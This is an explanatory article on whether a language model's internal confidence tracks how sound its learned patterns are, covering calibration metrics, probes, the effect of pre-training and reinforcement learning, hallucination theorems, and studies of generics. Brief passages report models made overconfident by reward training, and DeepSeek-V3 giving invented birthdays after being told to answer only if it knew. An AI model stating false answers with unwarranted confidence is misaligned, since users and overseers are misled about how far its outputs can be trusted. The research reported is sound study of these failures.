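# Does a language model's internal confidence track the soundness of what it has learned?

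## What would it mean for confidence to track soundness?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict how a text continues. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and these probabilities give one measure of the model's confidence in its output. Some of the patterns it learns almost never fail, some usually work, and some hold only because of an accident in how the text was put together. Users, and programs that act on a model's answers, often treat high confidence as a reason to trust an answer. That is reasonable only if confidence is related to the quality of the pattern behind the answer. It isn't obvious that it should be, because a pattern can be frequent in the text without being reliable.

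### Where the confidence comes from

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates how a language model works with the input "The Eiffel Tower is in". The network passes the input through a stack of layers and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary, giving "Paris" the highest. Tokens can be words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks. To write a longer text, the model adds a token to the input and runs again. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and it uses the hidden state at the last layer to make its prediction.

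An answer of several tokens gets its probability by multiplication. Write $q$ for the question and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ for the tokens of the answer $a$. Then

$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \cdot P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \cdots P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}).$$

The model computes the factors on the right one at a time, each from the question and the earlier tokens in the answer. If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "York" 0.95, the answer "New York" has a probability of 0.76. Long answers get low probabilities merely because they are long: twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.36. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 for the twenty tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a harder problem arises when many different answers would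 be right, because then no single sequence of tokens has the probability that matters.

Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability of the chosen option's letter by the total probability of all the options' letters.

Researchers can also decode a signal from the hidden states. They collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, record the hidden state at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from it. The linear probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) has the usual form,

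$$p(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where $z = 1$ stands for a right answer, $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

Verbal confidence is what a model states in words or numbers when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". The answer probability and the decoded signal both count as internal confidence, because measuring them requires looking inside the model, though Kumar and colleagues use the term only for the answer probability. Internal and verbal confidence can differ. For an early version of GPT-4, Kumar and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between answer probability and stated certainty. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, for the same answers, which of the two looks better calibrated can depend on how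 they are compared. A claim that a model "is confident" therefore needs to include how confidence was measured.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

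$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 24 of the 40 (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. This happens, for example, when a model is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a right answer) above a random negative one (a wrong answer). Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, while guessing gives 0.5, as does assigning 0.7 to every answer.

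AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are too high or too low. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with verbal confidence on the same 3,020 forecasts from one model. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for verbal confidence, but the ECEs were 0.044 and 0.093. Forecasts that the model stated with 0.93 confidence were correct only 70% of the time.

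Calibration is always relative to a particular set of questions. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration on text like its training data, but people also use models on other kinds of text.

### Rules, heuristics and spurious correlations

A language model can learn near-deterministic rules, which are patterns whose conclusions follow almost without exception. For example, when eight of the nine digits in a Sudoku row are in place, the last digit is forced. A model can also learn heuristics, which are usually right, and for a reason, but have real exceptions. For example, a film review containing the word "awesome" is usually favourable because the word expresses praise, but sometimes the reviewer is being sarcastic.

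A spurious correlation is a pattern that appears in the training data by coincidence or through a hidden common cause, and it fails when the circumstances behind it change. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a well-known case from image recognition. Photographers mostly find cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a classifier trained on their pictures may go by the colour of the ground and label a cow on sand as a camel. A model that relies on such a pattern uses a shortcut. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, study a similar correlation in text, between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces. Whether a pattern like this is useful or spurious can depend on where it is applied, since the surname is a decent heuristic in Moscow but a poor one in Chicago.

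How often a pattern holds in the training data doesn't distinguish these kinds of pattern. Budding describes an image model that recognised some horses by a watermark. Every horse picture in the training set carried the watermark, so the shortcut had no exceptions there, like the Sudoku rule. The test pictures came from the same collection, so testing didn't reveal the shortcut. Correct behaviour doesn't distinguish the patterns either. In another of Budding's examples, a network sorts cats from dogs, and its behaviour fits the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well until someone shows it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils.

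A pattern can be sound for prediction without being causal, as long as something keeps it true. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but such a correlation can still be reliable. Bell and Wang point to the tide and the brightness of the night, which go together because the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the correlation will last as long as the moon does, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

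### Strength and stability

Soundness is the degree to which a learned pattern rests on something that makes it true, so that it holds often and continues to hold when circumstances change. This definition has two parts, which can vary separately. Strength is how often the pattern holds in the training data, and stability is whether it still holds outside that data.

The pair comes from work on causal reasoning in people. In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) asked participants to play a scientist on a fictional planet and judge whether eating a plant gave the local lizards sore antennas. In both versions of the task, eating the plant raised the overall rate of soreness by roughly 40 percentage points. In one version, the effect was about the same whether the lizards drank salty or fresh water (36 and 38 points in one of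 the tables). In the other, it was 83 points with salty water and 1 point with fresh. Participants were more willing to endorse the causal claim in the stable version, although the average effect was no stronger.

*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) describes a hypothetical case that is closer to a language model's situation. A gene makes people take risks, and everyone who carries it happens to live where bungee-jumping is the easiest risk to take. In that population, the gene's causal link to bungee-jumping is as strong as its link to risk-taking, but the link to bungee-jumping would break if the carriers moved to a place where other risks were easier to take. Someone who had only the frequencies from that population could not tell which link would survive the move.

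*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) contrasts two cues that a model might use to recognise a favourable review, the word "awesome" and the exclamation mark. The word expresses the sentiment, while the mark can express surprise or emphasis. Suppose that each cue is right in 90% of training cases and that the model gives each a confidence of 0.9 (the figures are invented). The model is then used on complaints to an airline. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. "Awesome" is still right 90% of the time, but angry passengers use exclamation marks as often as happy ones.

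| Predictions | Confidence | Right in training | ECE in training | Right after the shift | ECE after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "awesome" (heuristic) | 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| From "!" (spurious) | 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Equal mix, in one bin | 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 70% | 0.2 |

Nothing distinguishes the two cues on the familiar data. Finer bins don't help because every prediction has a confidence of 0.9, and a larger sample of the same reviews doesn't help either. Sorting the predictions by cue shows 90% accuracy for both. The shift reveals the problem, but the pooled error of 0.2 doesn't identify its source, because two heuristics that had both fallen to 70% accuracy would produce the same error.

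Drops of this size occur in real models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on facts of several types, such as countries and genres, and gave each type its own sentence pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version completed 92% of the facts correctly when they appeared in their own type's pattern and 51% when they appeared in another type's. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, the model still gave the trained answer 90% of the time. These figures measure accuracy, so they show the instability but not how confident the model was.

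Bihani and Rayz measured calibration in five small BERT-era language models. On a news-classification task, all five had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, while more than 92% of their predictions relied on cue words that correlate with the label. That figure overstates their reliance on spurious cues, because it counts meaningful words such as "awesome" as well as exclamation marks. Still, the result shows that a model can have a near-perfect ECE with almost any mixture of meaningful and spurious cues.

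Calibration becomes more informative once the data come from several settings and one checks each setting separately. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, imagine a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of them turn out to be ill, in another 95%. With equal numbers from each, the pooled error would be 0, and yet the same score means different things in different places, which is a sign that the classifier may rely on something local. They make this the definition of a spurious correlation: the outcome still depends on the environment after one has taken the model's representation into account. A classifier escapes the charge, for the environments at hand, if

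$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha, E = e] = \alpha$$

for every score $\alpha$ that it gives in every environment $e$, where $f(X)$ is the classifier's score and $Y$ is 1 for illness and 0 for health. Going from there to environments nobody has seen takes more. Wald and colleagues prove the step for simple linear models with normally distributed data, and in their classification case it needs more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features. Web text doesn't come with labels for its environments, and where a cue has behaved the same way throughout the text there is no variation to detect.

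The question of whether confidence tracks soundness therefore has two parts. The first is whether confidence tracks strength, so that the forced Sudoku digit gets close to 1, "awesome" gets 0.9, and a pattern that holds 60% of the time gets 0.6. The second is whether it also tracks stability, so that something inside the model distinguishes "awesome" from the exclamation mark before the airline complaints arrive. A model could track strength perfectly without tracking stability at all.

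In the worked example, calibration on the training data requires an answer probability of 0.9 for each cue, so the probability can't also be lower for the fragile one. Any sign of stability would have to appear either as miscalibration on familiar text or in the hidden states. Cues overlap in real text, which makes them easier to distinguish. If reviews with "awesome" and no exclamation mark are favourable more often than reviews with only the mark, the training frequencies themselves separate the two.

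### Finding out what a hidden state does

A probe that reads stability or correctness from a model's hidden states shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Researchers intervene to test whether it does, and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) notes that work on probes often includes such a check. One method is steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the hidden states and observe how the model's behaviour changes. If adding a vector that represents confidence makes the model hedge or abstain less, that is evidence that the vector's direction influences behaviour.

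The other method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting internal activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to cause the change. If the output is still "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere, and the experimenter tries another layer or position. To study confidence, one would patch between a run with a confident answer and a run with a doubtful one, and check whether the patch changes the model's willingness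 to answer.

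## Why would training tie probability to reliability, and does it favour truth?

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The loss on each prediction is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it.

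### The probability that minimises the loss

Take a context $x$ that token $y$ follows with frequency $p(y \mid x)$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits the average loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p \log q \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p \log p}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses this identity to explain why pre-training promotes calibration.

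For a pattern that holds with frequency $f$, the loss is $-f \log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$. Its slope is $-f/q + (1-f)/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = f$. The table shows the result for three patterns, along with the loss from assigning 0.99 to every one.

| Pattern holds | Best probability | Loss at the best probability | Loss at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
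| 55% of the time | 0.55 | 0.688 | 2.078 |

An ideal learner would thus assign the right probabilities to a near-deterministic rule, a decent heuristic and a weak tendency without any notion of soundness. The derivation doesn't depend on why a pattern holds, so a heuristic and a spurious correlation that hold equally often get the same probability.

Real models never reach the minimum loss, so the argument also has to work for models that fall short of it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its favoured answer whenever its confidence is 70%. With two possible answers, its loss would fall by about 0.02 on each of these questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when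 no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pre-training leaves no easy improvements to be made.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a one-line version. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$ and renormalise. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss has size

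$$\delta = \left|\hat{p}(A) - p(A)\right|,$$

the gap between the total probability that the model gives to $A$ and the frequency of $A$ in the text. If there is a gap, some rescaling lowers the loss. This is a weaker property than a low expected calibration error (ECE), because it concerns a single threshold.

The experiments support the prediction for base models, which have only gone through pre-training. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Accuracy did not correlate with calibration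 error, so a weak model can evidently be as well calibrated as a strong one.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This too fits the theory, under which a model should be calibrated only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Models usually can't do this on problems that take several steps.

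### When a sound cue and a spurious cue compete

A text usually contains several cues, and the loss depends on what they predict together. Suppose a biography names a person's town of birth, which fixes the country. The surname ending "-kov", the correlation that Wang and colleagues studied, agrees with the country 90% of the time (an invented figure). Write $Y$ for the country, $S$ for the town and $C$ for the surname. Then

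$$P(Y \mid S, C) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Once the model has read the town, the surname adds no information about the country, so the best probability for the right country is 1 whichever country the surname suggests. Statisticians say that the sound cue (the town) screens off the spurious one (the surname). If the biography leaves out the town, the model has only the surname to use, and the best probability for the country the surname suggests is 0.9, assuming that the two possible countries are equally common.

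In intermediate cases, the model reads the sound cue imperfectly, perhaps because the town is obscure. Suppose its reading is right with probability $a$ and its mistakes are independent of the surname. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the town's country are $a/(1-a)$ multiplied by 9 when the surname agrees and divided by 9 when it doesn't.

| Reading of the town is right | Probability of the town's country, surname agrees | Probability of the town's country, surname disagrees |
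|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | 1 |
| 95% of the time | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 80% of the time | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 50% of the time (a guess) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At 80%, the best policy on the training text is to follow the surname whenever the two cues conflict. So training pushes a model away from a spurious cue only where the model can read a stronger one. The push depends on the sound cue's strength, not its stability. A spurious cue keeps its influence on hard cases, where people have most reason to check the model's confidence.

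Stability could affect the loss in one way, through the context $x$, which covers everything in the prompt, including signs of what kind of text it is. If the training data hold both film reviews and airline complaints, the loss is lowest for a model that recognises the genre and relies on the exclamation mark only in the reviews. When a cue varies between kinds of text, its instability is therefore an ordinary difference in frequency, which can affect the loss.

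Sometimes the prompt contains a reliable cue that the model can't use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the "She" and "He" versions of the sentence are equally common, it errs at least half the time, yet it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each ending a probability of 0.5. Modern models have similar limitations. DeepSeek-V3, asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

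### What later training does to the probabilities

The derivation covers pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model continues to predict tokens, now from chosen examples. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The optimum is then different. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, there are two possible answers, and the model gives the pattern's answer with probability $q$. The expected reward is

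$$qf + (1-q)(1-f) = (1-f) + q(2f-1),$$

which rises with $q$ whenever $f$ is above one half. The best $q$ is 1 for the pattern that holds 55% of the time, just as it is for the one that holds 99.9% of the time. If the optimisation runs to the end, the grades that pre-training produced disappear.

In practice training stops earlier, and confidence still partly ranks right answers above wrong ones. Xie and colleagues measured five open post-trained models. Their average ECE over seven tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, but their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was still 0.75 to 0.81. They then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, both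 made its confidence less reliable. The fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same division in three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO was markedly miscalibrated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and reports that the chat version's answers depended more on how someone phrased the question, which makes them less stable.

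*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular ones give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always has the better expected score. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer would lose 9 points.

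Reinforcement learning with a different reward can improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model according to its confidence in its own tokens, and reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. The miscalibration thus results from the reward developers choose.

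It is hard to know how far this applies to current commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI did publish such results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

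The derivation also assumes the frequencies are known, but a model has to estimate them from a finite sample. A pattern that fails once in a thousand cases has about a 90% chance of showing no exceptions in a hundred examples, and in that case the model can't distinguish it from a true rule. The problem is worse for facts that occur only once.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts that no one can work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. If 20% of such statements in the training data appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate implies that about 20% of such statements in future text will be absent from the training data. A model that never produced an unseen statement would therefore be miscalibrated. But the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly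 outnumber the true, so the new statements it produces will almost always be false.

The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a chosen failure probability),

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the model $g$ generates falsehoods $H$. $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures the model's miscalibration against the true distribution $p$, and $e^{-s}$ bounds the ratio of facts to falsehoods. If falsehoods outnumber facts a million to one and there are a billion documents, the last two terms total about 0.0005 at $\delta = 0.01$, so almost all of the 20% remains.

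The theorem requires strong assumptions. Each document contains at most one fact, the documents are independent draws from an unchanging world, and the training data contain no errors. Given the training data, the unseen statements must also be equally likely to be true and have equal expected frequencies. Kalai and Vempala relax this last condition but obtain a weaker bound. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the version without equal expected frequencies becomes vacuous once the corpus is large relative to the pool of unseen statements.

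Assuming error-free data strengthens the argument, because it shows that models hallucinate even in favourable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to facts that recur in the training data, such as the titles of well-known articles, or to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from learnable rules. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on either kind of fact.

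A language model can be built that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a question-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. However, it doesn't match the distribution of text. Their 2025 paper extends the theorem to prompts and to training data that contain "I don't know", and shows that an efficient algorithm can get close to the bound.

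In this theorem, calibration compares how often a model generates a statement with how often the statement occurs in natural text, whereas ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models are confident in their falsehoods. For an unknown birthday, a calibrated model that always names a date would give each of the 365 days a probability of about 0.003, so its internal confidence in any date it produced would be very low. DeepSeek-V3 behaved a little like this when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A false statement with high internal confidence needs another explanation, such as sharpening by reinforcement learning or a misleading pattern in the data.

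### Do models favour the true answer when the data contradict themselves?

Web text often contains right and wrong answers to the same question. If they are equally frequent, the cross-entropy optimum gives half the probability to each. A trained model might still lean towards the truth, since correct mathematics follows compact rules and mistakes are often haphazard. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch. The work is a single-author preprint, and its main models have 3.5 to 86 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones.

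The training text consisted of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, so a step such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11 instead. In the other, the errors were what Krestnikov calls coherent, meaning that a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, applied to every problem of a type.

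To measure a preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many wrong solutions are possible. Most earlier work used pairwise accuracy, the fraction of problems on which the model rates the correct solution above one particular wrong one.

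| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | One coherent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Pairwise accuracy is much higher than the share because the probability given to wrong solutions is split among many of them. Each problem had 12 possible random errors on average. A model that has no preference and can't predict which error will appear gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and about 0.04 to each wrong one, so the correct solution wins every comparison. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy exceeds chance by 37 points, while the share exceeds it by only 9. A second corpus with a different generator gave a share of 59.4% at the same model size.

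Small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't show a preference for falsehood. A related corpus contained no false rule, so the correct share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million.

When the false solutions followed the coherent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the true ones. They preferred the true solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. When true and false solutions were not equally common, the models preferred the more common kind. In the smallest models, when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to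 90% of pairs. Each problem had only one wrong solution, so vote-splitting can't affect these figures.

In an earlier version, Krestnikov also argued that models favour truth because it compresses better, so the preference should grow with the complexity of the false system. He cited a jump in pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. But the correct answer's share stayed at 48%, so the jump came from the two false rules splitting the vote. In a second test, a false rule added an offset to a product, and Krestnikov varied how many offsets the rule stored. At 86 million parameters, going from one offset to 64 raised the correct answer's share from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the data, but lowered it from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. He withdrew the claim, along with the claims that the effect appears at every size and that models actively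 favour coherent errors because they are simpler.

The single-offset case is an unexplained exception. The rule is coherent and allows only one possible error per problem, yet the correct share was above 50% at every model size, from 55.6% at 86 million parameters to 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation of why that would matter. Evidently, whether a model resists a false rule doesn't depend only on the rule's coherence.

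The predictability of errors seems to matter more than their complexity. In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed and varied how one was selected in the training data. When the selection was random, the correct share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When the last digit of a visible number determined the error, so that the model could learn which mistake to expect, the share dropped to between 43.1% and 44.7%. Selection by the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, gave 47.6% to 49.2%.

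This doesn't establish that the models came to prefer the false answer. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability shared between it and the error that the data had selected. The drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution, and the two training sets didn't contain the same problems. Architecture may also play a part, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older design gave the correct solution a share of only 51.2% against random errors.

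Even with these reservations, the results are discouraging for spurious correlations. Random mistakes partly cancel out because nothing in the problem predicts them. But a spurious correlation, such as a surname that goes with a birthplace or a watermark that goes with pictures of horses, is regular and easy to learn, like the last digit in Krestnikov's experiment. Nothing evident in next-token training would lead a model to discount such a pattern until the text contains enough exceptions.

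## Do models separate what holds in principle from what is merely common?

Spurious correlations would be less of a worry if models already gave a forced deduction a probability near 1, a useful heuristic a somewhat lower probability, and a spurious pattern one that was clearly lower still. No published study seems to have measured all three in the same model. Such a study would also need to compare patterns that held equally often in the training text, because pre-training alone leads a model to give more probability to patterns that hold more often.

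The claim therefore rests on partial tests, most of which record a model's answers rather than its probabilities. Few control for frequency in the text. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) has a useful control for two of the three kinds, deductions and spurious features. The model must decide whether a conclusion can be proved from what it is given. In the original dataset, features such as token counts correlate with the right answer, so a model could do well without deducing anything. The researchers added pairs of problems that are nearly identical on these features but have opposite answers. This greatly weakened the correlations, although a network could still exploit more complicated ones.

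Games and puzzles also provide deductions with known rules. A sound pattern is harder to define for everyday facts, and most of the experiments borrow a distinction from psychology.

### Wings and passengers

A generic is a sentence that attributes a property to a kind of thing, such as "tigers are striped" or "cars have radios". Both are true, but psychologists call the first property principled, because tigers have stripes by virtue of being tigers, and the second statistical, because radios are merely common in cars.

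The distinction between what holds in principle and what is merely common is close to the one between stability and strength. Most cars have radios, but manufacturers might stop fitting them if drivers switched to listening on their phones. The two distinctions aren't identical, though. "Ducks lay eggs" describes a principled property that most ducks lack at any given time, because only adult females lay eggs. It is a weak prediction about a random duck, but it will hold for as long as there are ducks.

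Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models learn this distinction from text. They first presented the work at a 2024 conference, so the newest model they tested is GPT-4. They had 84 people rate how true 208 generics were on a scale from −3 to +3, with and without a "because" clause, as in "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings." Adding the clause lowered the rating for "airplanes have wings" only from 2.9 to 2.6, but it lowered the rating for "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6.

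Principled properties also tend to be more common, which could explain the difference. The participants therefore rated prevalence (how likely an airplane is to have wings) and cue validity (how likely something with wings is to be an airplane). Hu and colleagues then used regression to check whether the "because" ratings still predicted which properties were principled after accounting for prevalence. For people, the relationship was almost as strong as before.

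Six older models with at most 125 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2, failed this test. Hu and colleagues compared each model's internal vectors for the kind and the property using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The vector for "airplanes" was closer to those for principled properties than to those for statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared once the regression included prevalence.

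GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions as the participants, 15 times per statement. After controlling for prevalence, GPT-3.5's "because" ratings barely predicted the type of property (t = 2.05, where about 2 is the usual threshold for detecting an effect), while GPT-4's predicted it clearly (t = 5.18). The item-by-item correlation with people's "because" ratings was 0.21 to 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

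The jump from the older models to GPT-4 is hard to interpret because the measurement also changed. The older models were measured by cosine similarity, which can't represent "because", so they were never tested on the question GPT-4 answered. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is cleaner. Both of those results are written ratings, though, so they show that GPT-4 can draw the distinction when asked about it, but not whether it gives the two kinds of property different probabilities when it writes ordinary text.

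Frequency in text could still explain the result. The prevalence ratings measure how common a property is in the world, which can differ a lot from how often people write about it. Nearly every car has door handles, but few sentences mention them. GPT-4 might have learned the distinction from how often people write about wings and passengers, and in what kinds of sentence. Hu and colleagues don't know why GPT-4 succeeded, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data.

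### Generics in twelve models

Prevalence is a poor guide to which generics people accept. They accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, start from an equation that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings of 64 generics:

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01\,(P \times C).$$

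Here $A$ is acceptability from −3 to +3, $P$ is prevalence from 0 to 100, and $C$ is cue validity from −3 to +3. Because of the last term, prevalence matters less for distinctive properties. With these rounded coefficients, raising prevalence from 30 to 90 adds 3 points to acceptability when cue validity is −1, but only 0.9 points when it is 2.5. A distinctive property can therefore be fairly rare and still support a generic, as in "mosquitoes carry malaria".

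Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models to rate the acceptability, prevalence and cue validity of the original items and of 732 generics that occur naturally in text. Six of the models were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger models that answered directly, and two were recent reasoning models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. For nearly all models, prevalence and cue validity both predicted which of the natural generics about properties the model accepted. The interaction between the two was weaker than in people and rarely significant for an individual model on the original items.

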